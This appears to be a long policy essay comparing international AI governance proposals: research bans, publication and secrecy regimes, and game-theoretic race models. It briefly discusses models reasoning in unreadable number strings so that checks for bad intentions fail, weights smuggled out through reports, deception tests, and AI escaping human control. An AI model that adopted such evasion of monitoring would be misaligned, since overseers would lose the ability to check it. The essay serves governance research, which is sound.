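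The technical body could exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, along with work on self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Exempt runs could exceed 10²⁴ operations under supervision. But a safety evaluation tests how a model behaves, and the draft does not specify whether training a new model to be safer would qualify. The head of the technical body would decide, and either the United States or China could veto the exemption. The draft also does not connect these exemptions to the rules on research, so a team might receive permission for its training run and then learn that the method it had developed was banned.

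Researchers would still have many existing models to study. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ operations each, and the weights of many were public. Members could continue to run these models and retrain them with up to 10²³ operations, subject to the same inspections above 10²². Interpretability researchers would lose little at first, but the longer the halt lasted, the more they would need to know whether their findings applied to models nobody was allowed to build.

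### Checking what researchers do

A research ban is easier to check because there are few specialists. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom may be critical to frontier development. To get the 5,000 figure, they added up the 2,708 contributors listed in publications on six developers' models and allowed for companies that publish no such lists. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. In his later paper, Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the total number of people who matter.

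American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on related ones, and the researcher's own government could observe. The officials could also track where these people work and place auditors inside organisations that used to develop AI. Whistleblowers would receive protection from retaliation and offers of asylum for themselves and their families, and confidentiality contracts could not stop them from reporting a violation.

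Scher expands this into a list of 28 measures but takes no position on which research to ban. Organisations whose legitimate work resembles banned work might have to register research plans in advance, submit results for review before publication, let AI systems screen their code, and accept monitoring software on staff computers. In the strictest version, researchers would work in secure rooms like those Belfield expects for his partnership. Scher also suggests strong incentives for whistleblowers, citing the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

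Many safety researchers would be among the most closely watched people, because they know how frontier models work and use similar code and chips. A chemist using AI to find new drugs would face fewer questions than an interpretability researcher at a former frontier company. Some researchers might move to topics that attract less attention, even if their original work was legal. Scher acknowledges that some of the measures may prove undesirable on closer study, and that the later effects of research are hard to predict, which would make decisions on registered plans unreliable.

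Counting specialists also becomes less useful as AI systems take over research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. One of his measures is to scan users' requests and models' outputs for restricted research. But a safety researcher debugging a training experiment may send an AI assistant the same request as a capability researcher. The scanner would then have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which officials find difficult, using only a fragment of each project.

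### Restricting capabilities instead of methods

MacAskill would let outsiders do much more. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he proposes that the project have a monopoly only on training runs that are very large and aimed at certain dangerous capabilities. The main one is the ability to meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, which he expects would make progress too fast for people to control or adapt to. The monopoly would also cover very large runs aimed at other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered pathogens.

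MacAskill offers two ways to enforce this. Companies could need permission for every very large training run, granted if they were trustworthy, accepted oversight and agreed not to improve automated AI research. Or governments could let companies start such runs freely but make it illegal to produce a system that meaningfully improved automated AI research. He considers the permit system more restrictive but less risky. Only a handful of companies could afford runs this large, so under either system the project could audit their models during training or place supervisors on their staff.

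MacAskill admits that nobody can specify the prohibited capabilities precisely, but he points out that governments enforce laws against financial fraud without a complete definition of it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because fraud usually involves an intention to deceive, whereas a company could make AI research easier to automate without any bad intention, simply by building a better programming assistant. The project would have to decide how much of this side effect to tolerate in a very profitable product.

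The proposal also encourages capabilities that help society deal with rapid change. MacAskill's examples, which he calls "artificial wisdom", are AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, negotiating agreements and rapid education. Governments could support them through grants, prizes or advance commitments to buy them, or the project could build them itself. He thinks companies would accept this more readily than a general ban, and that other countries would have less reason to race if they could use the results.

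His examples don't include AI for safety research. Governments could add it, but given the overlap in skills, the project would probably also have to restrict it. Human safety researchers would have far more freedom than under the MIRI agreement, since they could develop and publish any training method and try it in all but the largest training runs.

The plan would also create demand for safety research on how well models can resist retraining. MacAskill worries that third parties could retrain a permitted model until it had prohibited capabilities. If they could do so cheaply, restricting the original training run would achieve little. To test a model's resistance, researchers would have to try to break its protections, so this plan, like Belfield's licensing scheme, would need to exempt them.

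### What rival governments could study together

An international project that included rivals would also need to decide which topics the rivals could research together. A government may let its own scientists study a topic but not want to share the results. Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in cooperation on safety research. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared infrastructure.

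Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of research and found that two, shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI, seemed particularly suitable for cooperation. Tests of whether a model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons are more sensitive, because the test materials may reveal secrets. Improving training from human feedback could make everyone's AI more capable. Bucknall and colleagues judged only the risks of cooperation, not its benefits, so the topics easiest to share may not be the ones that reduce danger most.

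In the early 1960s the United States set a precedent for sharing safety technology when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries benefited from preventing accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons. An AI safety method would be similarly easy to share if its inventors could explain it without describing the model it protects. A standard procedure for reporting incidents meets this condition, but a technique that depends on detailed knowledge of how a particular model was trained does not.

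Scientists already cooperate without waiting for governments. From 2017 to 2022, American AI safety researchers had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most American papers had no foreign co-author. A project that limited joint work to verification and protocols could therefore leave these scientists less free to cooperate than before.

The restrictions could also affect some research on verification. Under MIRI's draft agreement, members would support research on monitoring chips but restrict research on training models across scattered sites. Inspectors cannot recognise hidden training of this kind unless somebody has studied how well it works. In April 2026, MIRI's own governance team published an analysis of how to detect such training during a pause. Parts of a similar study might count as restricted research under the draft.

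### Four research projects under three sets of rules

The disagreements are easier to see in particular cases. The projects below are invented, and the verdicts follow from the wording of each proposal, since none of the authors has addressed these examples. Bucknall and colleagues consider whether rival governments could safely do the work together, not whether to permit it.

| Research project | MIRI agreement | MacAskill's capability rule | Joint work between rivals |
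|---|---|---|---|
| A university team looks for signs of deception inside a public model, using eight H100s | Permitted, unless it leads to much better training methods | Permitted | Possible if the results do not improve capabilities |
| A company retrains a public model with a new human-feedback method, using 5 × 10²² operations | Needs inspectors' approval and a place on the whitelist | Permitted, because the run is small | Risky, because both sides' models could become more capable |
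| A public institute retrains a model on virology papers with 10²¹ operations, to see how much it could help an attacker | Permitted without approval | Permitted at this size | Risky, because the results could help weapons makers |
| A company trains an AI system to plan and run safety experiments, using 2 × 10²⁷ operations | Prohibited without a special exemption | Reserved for the international project | Risky, because one side could use it to move ahead |

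The proposals differ most clearly on the feedback method. The MIRI agreement restricts it because new training methods can make computing limits obsolete, even when the training run itself is small. MacAskill's rule does not cover it because the company is not using enough computing power to build a dangerous system. If methods improve only threefold a year, his project would have several years to notice a problem and lower its threshold. If they improve sixtyfold, the first annual review could come too late.

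The virology test falls below both computing limits, but its results could be dangerous. An international project would need a separate rule for it, perhaps like the limits governments already place on some pathogen research. Under such a rule, the institute could run the test securely and share only a general conclusion with foreign partners.

Automated safety research would face fewer restrictions if the company used an existing model instead of training a new one. Neither MacAskill's rule, which covers only training, nor the MIRI agreement's training limits would apply, though the company would still have to avoid producing restricted research. When Scher and colleagues drafted the agreement, they thought it was not obvious that running the models of August 2025 could bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved, and by June 2026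 Scher was considering whether chips should run only approved models. The longer governments wait to sign such an agreement, the more useful existing models would be to safety researchers, but the reasons to deny researchers access to them would also be stronger.

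## Arguments for publishing and for withholding research

Researchers may be allowed to study a topic but not to publish the results. The fullest comparison of publication rules for advanced AI accompanies the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the group puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%.

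Under Plan A, the two governments would jointly regulate many competing companies, each with its own data centres, rather than run a single international project. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries among the plan's aims, whereas an exclusive project would concentrate it. Under either arrangement, someone has to decide what outsiders may learn. The plan's transparency supplement examines this choice, although some of its arguments apply only where companies compete.

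### Four sets of rules

The supplement describes four regimes. Under each, the American and Chinese governments can each check what the other's data centres are doing without trusting each other, model weights are secure against theft by states, and the public can still use AI models.

| Regime | What leaves the secure site for the outside world | Who can run large experiments | How well outsiders can judge a safety case |
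|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all methods, code and results | Anyone who buys computing time | Very well |
| Filtered transparency | Reports approved by both governments, and staff with what they remember | Researchers inside the site | It depends on how much the governments black out |
| Algorithmic security | No information about the research | Researchers who may not leave the site | Hardly at all |
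| Ban on large-scale AI research | Nothing, because there is no such research | Nobody | There are no new models to judge |

Except under the ban, companies would train models in research data centres and send the weights to separate centres that only run approved models for customers.

Under total research transparency, each research centre would store the weights and some of the training data in a database that no human, including the company's own staff, could read. A second database would hold the code, the prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write down as they work. Anyone could request material from it, and everything that left the centre would also go into a free public archive. Outsiders could test partly trained versions of a model or ask an AI system to analyse a training run.

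To prevent theft of the model weights, the centres would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and auction the capacity. At that rate, a two-megabyte paper would take two seconds to send. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take 23 days even if a thief had the whole channel. The limit would therefore barely affect the publication of papers. It would slow down a patient thief who hid pieces of the weights in ordinary requests, but would not stop them.

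Filtered transparency would put the researchers inside a secure site with American and Chinese auditors, who would report on the models' abilities and safety. The researchers could go home, and the AI Futures Project expects most leaks to happen that way. Algorithmic security would prevent these leaks by forbidding researchers and auditors to leave or to communicate with anyone outside. It would also stop the auditors' reports, because somebody could hide parts of the weights in them. Governments would then have to trust the auditors almost completely, since nobody outside would know enough to check their work.

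The ban resembles the halt that MIRI has drafted. Governments could enforce it through declarations and physical inspections, without seeing anyone's methods. The AI Futures Project treats it as a separate plan, Plan S, which one author thinks might be better than Plan A.

### How much a covert project would learn

The supplement gives very rough guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. The figure for total transparency is below 100% partly because some progress consists of large datasets, which are much harder to pass on than ideas. The group says its members are not security experts and would like people who are to make their own forecasts.

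Suppose that better methods make AI development inside the regime ten times as efficient. If the percentages apply on a logarithmic scale, a covert project with access to the leaks would become about 4.7 times as efficient under total transparency, 3.0 times under filtered transparency and 1.4 times under algorithmic security. This scale is an assumption, but it suits improvements that multiply one another. On a linear scale, the figures would be 7.0, 5.2 and 2.3.

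On either scale, filtered transparency protects less than one might expect. The project would lose most of its public scrutiny, and nearly half of the progress would still leak. To reduce leaks much further, the project would have to confine its staff, which would make it even harder to recruit researchers than under the security rules that worry Belfield.

The difference between the regimes also grows as methods improve. If methods improved a hundredfold, the covert project would gain a factor of about 22 under total transparency and 1.9 under algorithmic security. This helps to explain why the AI Futures Project wants governments to hold back the development of new methods, which cannot leak if nobody has invented them, and wants most improvement to come from additional chips.

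A covert project would also have far fewer chips. The group assumes it would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research. The covert project would therefore have about 1/200 of the computing power of open research, and would stay far behind even if every method leaked. But if some level of capability is enough to cause a catastrophe, leaks would still be dangerous, because the covert project would reach that level sooner even without catching up.

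### Whether openness would improve safety research

The AI Futures Project's first argument for total transparency is that it would give more researchers access to the models. In 2026, only a small fraction of the people with the skills for alignment research can study the latest models. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, estimated in an earlier essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), that openness could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety cases and looking for faults in the models.

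More reviewers can make a large difference if they think independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each reviewer has a 5% chance of spotting a fatal flaw in a safety case. Twenty reviewers would all miss it 36% of the time, while 200 would almost never all miss it. If the reviewers all made the same assumptions, the extra 180 would help much less. Outsiders are useful partly because they are less likely to share the developer's assumptions.

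The pace of research would grow more slowly than the number of researchers, because they would all need chips. Outsiders would have to buy computing time in the same data centres as the companies, and university groups could easily be outbid. An international project could reserve some of its computing power for them, as Petropoulos and colleagues propose for safety research inside their laboratory.

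Ajeya Cotra argues for total transparency in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She recently led a review of AI companies' risks for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. She had to justify each question to the companies in advance, which left little room to find risks she had not thought of. Once a wider group could discuss the answers, it raised a series of new considerations. This was only one review, but it suggests a problem with any selective disclosure, because the people choosing what to release may not know which details will matter.

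Publication also affects who can advise governments. Officials deciding which methods are too dangerous need advice from experts who have seen the latest evidence. If only companies have seen it, those experts work for the businesses that the officials regulate. Rival companies can check one another to some extent, but they share an interest in avoiding industry-wide rules. Publication would let academics, courts and campaign groups examine the evidence too. This argument is even stronger for an exclusive project, because no rival companies would remain and, without publication, only the project's own staff could assess its work.

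Better information would not by itself produce a decision. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let models gain new abilities after release and so undermine safety cases that rely on testing beforehand. Researchers around the world notice and argue about it in public, American regulators want a ban, Chinese regulators disagree, and the two presidents threaten each other until Xi gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical essay that favours public knowledge of how companies train AI, objects that the plan contains no procedure for settling such disputes. The AI Futures Project answered that it had debated how much structure to impose, and that handling cases one by one in the open would still be better than current practice. This objection applies less to an international project, because it would need some kind of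 voting rules, like those in MacAskill's treaty.

Openness might also weaken the incentive to race. Many models reason in words before they answer, and people can check this reasoning for bad intentions. A company might gain an advantage by building a model that reasons in long strings of numbers, which nobody can read. The AI Futures Project thinks companies would have little reason to do this if every competitor could copy the method at once.

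Participants in the online discussion of the plan raised several doubts. A company can profit from being first even if others copy its method a few months later. Many researchers like to publish, so a company that has to publish may find it easier to hire them. Companies could also turn to methods that only work with their own data or hardware. According to one participant, Romeo Dean, another of the plan's authors, found the point about publishing compelling when an interviewer put it to him, and accepted that regulation must be the main way to slow progress. The AI Futures Project sees some of this effect as an advantage because it is happy for companies to invest less in new methods.

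The argument about racing has little force for an exclusive project, because its members would already have banned the competitors whose incentives openness is supposed to change. Publication could still reassure outside countries that the project was not preparing to dominate them, but would also give them the methods to compete.

Finally, openness would make cheating harder. A company planning a forbidden training run might guess what a few overworked auditors would check, but could not predict what thousands of strangers would look for in public records. Cotra adds that the rules would not have to cover every case in advance, because outsiders could point out when a company broke the spirit of the rules. However, the records would cover only declared data centres, so a covert project would have access to everyone else's results while leaving no records of its own.

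Regulators would also have to act on what the public found. One participant in the discussion imagines an Indian company that publishes a harmless-looking paper about training data, with too little detail to reproduce the work. Academics suspect that the model has become more capable and write to the American regulator, which has 200 staff and many other complaints. By the time the regulator has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied the technique. The participant doubts that governments could slow progress more than twofold in this way. Public scrutiny of thousands of experiments would produce many such complaints, most of them false alarms.

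The AI Futures Project worries that total transparency may lead companies to avoid research likely to produce embarrassing results, such as tests for misbehaviour, and to do safety research mainly for show. Outsiders with access to the models could run the missing tests, which would solve part of the problem. But company staff often know best where to look for misbehaviour, and they would have a reason to avoid looking. An international project would have the same incentive, because member governments could withdraw their support after bad results.

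### The case for secrecy

The strongest advocate of secrecy in the discussion of Plan A argues that if researchers can communicate freely, they will probably discover and publish a learning method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. This participant wants to restrict advanced methods to people with security clearances and make it a crime to pass them on. The United States and China would each place officials in the other's laboratories. The restrictions would slow research drastically, as intended. As evidence that sharing speeds up progress, the participant cites the transformer, which other companies could build on because Google published it.

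Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would have some benefits but would probably make the public worse at judging AI risks and safety cases, in addition to the usual drawbacks of limiting speech. He would consider them if there were enough political support and a way to reduce the drawbacks.

Lukas Finnveden asked what would happen once researchers found an extremely efficient method. Both governments would know it, because each would have officials in the other's laboratories. Either could then use it in secret, probably with more chips and knowledge than any private group, so he wondered how the agreement would survive. The advocate of secrecy answered that it would be better for two governments to have the method than for everyone to, but still saw a 95% probability that human extinction would follow within three years. On that view, secrecy only allows more time for some unforeseen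 solution.

Finnveden's question shows that secrecy has a limit. Secrecy would keep a dangerous method from criminals and small states, which is quite valuable, but not from the two governments best able to exploit it. Secrecy in an international project that included both governments would have the same limit.

How much small groups could do with a published method depends on how many chips it needs. Another participant estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. Scher's evidence that about half of the innovations in two recent models needed only a few chips seems to conflict with this. Both could be right if the innovations that needed few chips contributed only a small part of the total improvement. If so, publishing most methods would help small groups little, but one exception could matter more than all the other methods.

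"Lock Down the Labs," an essay in the 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, is mainly about theft. It argues that companies need to protect algorithmic secrets years before they need the same security for weights, because the weights of current models will soon be obsolete, while researchers are already developing the methods for AGI. It predicts that within a few years these methods will matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. If that is right, a covert AI project's shortage of chips is much less reassuring than it seems.

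The AI Futures Project agrees that leaks would help covert projects, but it thinks that keeping methods secret from a determined state is extremely hard and that bad regulation is a greater danger than covert projects. The two positions also have different political aims, since a joint project with China would have no lead over China to protect.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) raises a further problem that would grow over time. Companies under Plan A could research new methods but would have to publish them, and governments would then decide which were too dangerous to use. Powerful methods that everyone had agreed not to use would accumulate in public, and a government that broke the agreement could put them all into practice almost immediately.

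Under the plan, the world's AI computing power would also grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. Forethought therefore calculates that if the agreement broke down in 2033, the resulting explosion would be 25 times as fast as it would have been without the plan. In 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast, so an explosion that would have lasted a year could be over within a day.

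Secrecy would only partly contain a forbidden method, because whoever discovered it would still know it. Publication increases the number of governments and companies that could use it, and Forethought is particularly worried that China would catch up with American methods. It suggests improving AI through better software first, while governments ban new chip factories and data centres. But software progress leaks more easily than chips do, so this approach would need much better security and more methods that only work on very large clusters. A project that relies mainly on more chips can therefore safely publish more than one that relies on new ideas.

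Another participant in the discussion notes that publication is also hard to reverse. A secret project can open up later, but nobody can withdraw a method once thousands of people have read it. This is a good reason to delay releasing a finding while reviewers check it, but a weaker reason to keep a whole project secret, because the people who would have to open it may by then have mistakes to hide.

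### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Kokotajlo used to think openness would make things worse by intensifying competition, which the least careful or most aggressive developer would win. In *Training AGI in Secret*, he explains why he now thinks the opposite. Companies are already racing about as hard as they can, so announcements would not make them go much faster, and he expects the Chinese government to find out about American progress anyway. He had also treated openness as a choice between releasing everything, including the weights, and releasing nothing, and had underestimated the danger that even well-meaning people would abuse the power advanced AI gave them.

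Kokotajlo guesses that frontier capabilities typically exist for three to nine months before the public hears about them. Developers of AGI would want to wait longer, because they would fear public anger, competitors and officials who might shut them down. A few dozen people would have to find out whether the systems were trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outsiders, because each additional expert could leak information. He thinks the most likely outcome is a superhuman system that its owners wrongly believe to be safe.

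This prediction assumes the secret will last. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists several reasons why it might not: developers may need large numbers of customers to train their systems, foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice, and the risk of leaks grows with the number of people who know. These factors make complete secrecy less likely, but they do little to help safety research. A foreign intelligence agency that discovers a hidden model will not usually publish its faults or invite academics to study it.

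Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish the scores of their best internal models and promise not to train AGI in secret. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. Each company would keep a public safety case up to date and let its employees criticise it without prior approval. He accepts that this would let dangerous people learn some things earlier.

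These measures are much more modest than full research transparency. They would reveal what the models can do and why the developer considers them safe, but not necessarily how to train them. An international project could therefore adopt them with less risk of helping covert projects, and they would fill the gap on publication in MacAskill's treaty. They would not provide the freedom to explore that Cotra lacked in her review. Someone who can question a model but knows little about its training may discover that it lies but be unable to find out why.

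Cotra expects governments to settle for less than total transparency, probably based on independent auditors. Total transparency would wipe out extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead over China. An international project would have the advantage of owning its methods from the start, so once member governments had dealt with the companies' existing secrets, they would not have to fight over each new one.

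### Which findings help defenders more than attackers

People disagree much less about whether to publish a particular finding than about whether to publish research in general. Any publication can help both people who want to prevent harm and people who want to cause it. Kokotajlo argues that publishing safety cases and lists of capabilities mostly helps those who want to prevent harm. In his view, rival governments already know much of the content through spying, and the rest does little to help them build better models, while outside reviewers need the information to find mistakes.

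If a researcher discovers that a standard test for deception gives the wrong answer, every developer that relies on the test needs to know. Publishing the finding would tell an attacker only that some models may be less honest than people thought. The project should therefore publish it quickly, even if it is embarrassing.

Publishing a way around a model's safeguards is risky because attackers can use it as soon as they read about it. Whether to publish depends on whether the developer can repair the model first. If the project runs every copy itself, it can install the repair everywhere and then publish both the attack and the repair. If anyone can download the weights, old copies will remain vulnerable for as long as people keep them. Keeping a model's weights secret can therefore make it safer to publish research about the model.

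Cheaper training methods are the hardest case. One critic of total transparency points out that attackers could apply a new method to models whose weights are already public, without stealing anything. There is no way to fix this problem. A method that works only on hundreds of thousands of chips is much less risky, since few attackers have that many. Reviewers can estimate how many chips a method needs before it is released.

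Some methods that need little compute would make models more capable and also safer, for instance by making their reasoning easier to read. If the project withheld such a method, other developers would keep building less readable models. If it published the method, a covert project could use it to become more capable. Reviewers would have to weigh the number of legitimate developers who would adopt the method against the progress a covert project could make with it. An exclusive project would leave few legitimate frontier developers outside it to benefit, so the case for publishing such methods would be weaker than it is today. The project's critics would still need to know enough about the method to judge the safety case, perhaps by examining it on site under the same security rules as the staff.

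## Models of how centralisation changes the pace of safety research

Merging several AI developers into one project could change the pace of safety research. Researchers would feel less pressure from rival developers, and the project might gain a long lead that it could use for safety work. It would also pool computing power and staff. But fewer teams would pursue independent ideas, and decisions would probably take longer.

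Game theorists have modelled competition between developers, and economists have studied how many teams should work on one problem. None of the models below covers all of these effects, and nobody has measured their inputs for AI, such as how hostile two developers are to each other. The models can still help identify which facts about a project would matter most.

### Racing between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 1,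 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ percentage points. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to the team, because either AI would avoid disaster with probability s, and a rival's success is worth e less to the team than its own. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case lowering safety only makes a disaster more likely. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(e × n). If that value is above 1, teams choose full safety.

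With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would both choose full safety, while five teams would choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win without reducing safety, so it has less to lose by reducing it.

Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results for two sets of values. In the lower half, the rivals are less hostile, but capability differences also matter less relative to cutting corners.

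| Values | Teams | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

For these values, two teams are always safer than five. Five can be safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners here, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one. Armstrong and colleagues regard this as a special case and recommend encouraging teams to merge.

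The model is more about teams' willingness to be careful than about safety research. In it, every team already knows how to make its AI completely safe and only has to decide whether to accept the delay. A project with no rivals would therefore never cause a disaster in the model, but a real one could take every precaution its researchers knew of and still overlook a fault. Less racing would give researchers more time, but the model cannot be used to estimate how much they would discover in that time.

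### What rivals know about one another

The race in the table is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Governments could hardly arrange that, since developers test their own models. In practice, the choice is between developers knowing only their own capability and knowing everyone's.

When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity. Most of the danger therefore comes from close races. At full enmity, a lead of 0.2 gives a 20% chance of a safe outcome, and a lead of 0.8 gives 80%. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak teams that gamble on their rivals being weak too. With two teams, making capabilities public raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the upper half of the table and lowers it from 56% to 42% in the lower half.

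This matters if an international project still has a serious rival. If the project published the scores of its best internal models, as Kokotajlo recommends for companies, the rival would learn how close behind it was. Total research transparency would have a larger effect, because the rival could also copy the project's methods and shorten its lead. The model therefore gives a reason to be cautious about revealing capabilities and training methods, but hardly any reason to withhold safety findings that reveal neither. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust rivals would need to agree to stop cutting corners on safety.

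A later paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), makes the argument about capabilities more precise. It models two states and allows for luck, so the state with the higher score does not always win. How often it wins depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A state that is ahead by 0.1 after subtracting safety levels wins 55% of the time at a decisiveness of 2, 65% at 6 and 88% at 20. At infinite decisiveness it always wins, as in the original model.

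In a more decisive race, the same cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In the main simulation, which assumes high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows which methods will work, and high once the remaining steps are clear. A project might therefore do best to be open about its capabilities at first and more guarded later.

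It is hard to know which stage AI has reached. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many people expected AGI within ten years. If those people are right, the race may already be decisive enough for disclosure of capabilities to increase the risk.

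Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 against the Soviet Union's 4. Credible disclosure might have prevented that build-up. But when the Soviet Union demonstrated its progress by launching Sputnik, the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, and each outcome had many other causes, so the cases are not a test of it.

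In another version of the model, the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster. Both states then take less care, because each benefits less from its own precautions when the other may cause a disaster anyway. This is an argument for an exclusive project over a shared laboratory, whose leaders might decide that their own caution was pointless if private developers were running dangerous experiments.

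### Competition that survives a merger

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask how much racing a merger of Western developers would prevent. Such a merger would leave China outside. Even among the Western developers, they think the benefit may be smaller than it seems, because teams within the project could compete with one another and regulation might have restrained separate companies without a merger.

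Competition can also improve safety research. Davidson and Hadshar point out that companies have reasons to look for faults in competitors' systems and to publish safety work that makes them look more responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can recognise them. A single project would lose these incentives and would have to replace them with rules, such as a duty to publish safety findings or to pay outsiders for finding faults. Such rules are less dependable than competition because managers can relax them when they become inconvenient.

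Centralisation could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Combining Western computing power would speed up development and might lengthen the lead, which would make it easier to slow down later. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal model weights, or obstructing the project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the most advanced chips. Bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could also cancel out the gain from pooling computing power. If Western governments had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

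Davidson and Hadshar conclude that nobody should be confident about the overall effect. Their best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They expect such a project to do little to prevent AI systems from escaping human control, partly because they think it would intensify the race with China. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thought the risk was much higher would give more weight to any extra time the project gained for safety research.

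Most of their doubts about racing would disappear if China were a full member. The project might still have to deal with covert projects and competition between its own teams, but no other country would have a comparable programme to accelerate. However, a project that included China would be much harder to set up.

### Spending a lead on safety

MacAskill's case for an exclusive project depends on it gaining a long lead by building faster. Under the plan in his Forethought note, the project would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times as large as companies would otherwise carry out. He accepts that AGI would arrive earlier in return for a lead long enough to let the project stop and start development when safety required it.

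Suppose, with invented numbers, that competing companies would build dangerously capable models in five years, with the leader three months ahead, and that a single project would build them in four years, with a lead of 15 months. If the leading company and the project each used their entire lead for safety research, both would have five years and three months for it in total. Centralisation would add no research time, but a year of the research would take place after the dangerous models existed instead of before.

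Giving up early research time to gain late research time is worthwhile if a month of late research is worth more than a month of early research. Davidson and Hadshar think safety work is especially valuable between human-level and superintelligent AI. Researchers could then examine the actual models and use them as assistants. But some problems may need a theory that takes people years to develop, and a few extra months at the end would not make up for a lost year. The late months would also be more dangerous, since thieves could steal the finished models during the pause and immediately end the project's lead.

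Rendall and colleagues doubt that a country would use its lead to work on safety. They criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* that the United States should stay well ahead so that it can use part of its lead to work on alignment. They think he assumes that China would not start a war to prevent an American monopoly and that the US government would care enough about safety to slow down. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. An international project might do better if other members could insist on a pause, but under MacAskill's treaty the United States could win most votes alone.

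A lead also affects the country that is behind. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of technology races, a trailing country that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model in which a larger gap reduces the risk when enmity is low but increases it when enmity is high. A very hostile rival that is far behind may think it can win only by abandoning precautions. In that case, the project's lead would give it time to be careful but also make its rival more reckless.

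*The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the lagging rival gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both sides do better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it, so no outside authority has to enforce it. The leader could sensibly include safety methods in what it shares, because it also benefits when its rival uses them.

### Pooled resources and independent approaches

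Merging developers would not automatically increase the resources for safety research. If five companies of equal size each spend a tenth of their computing power on safety, a single project that spends a tenth of the combined total has the same amount for safety, but it can run one experiment five times as large as any company could. This would help researchers studying faults that appear only at scale. Researchers who need many small experiments would gain little beyond not repeating one another's work.

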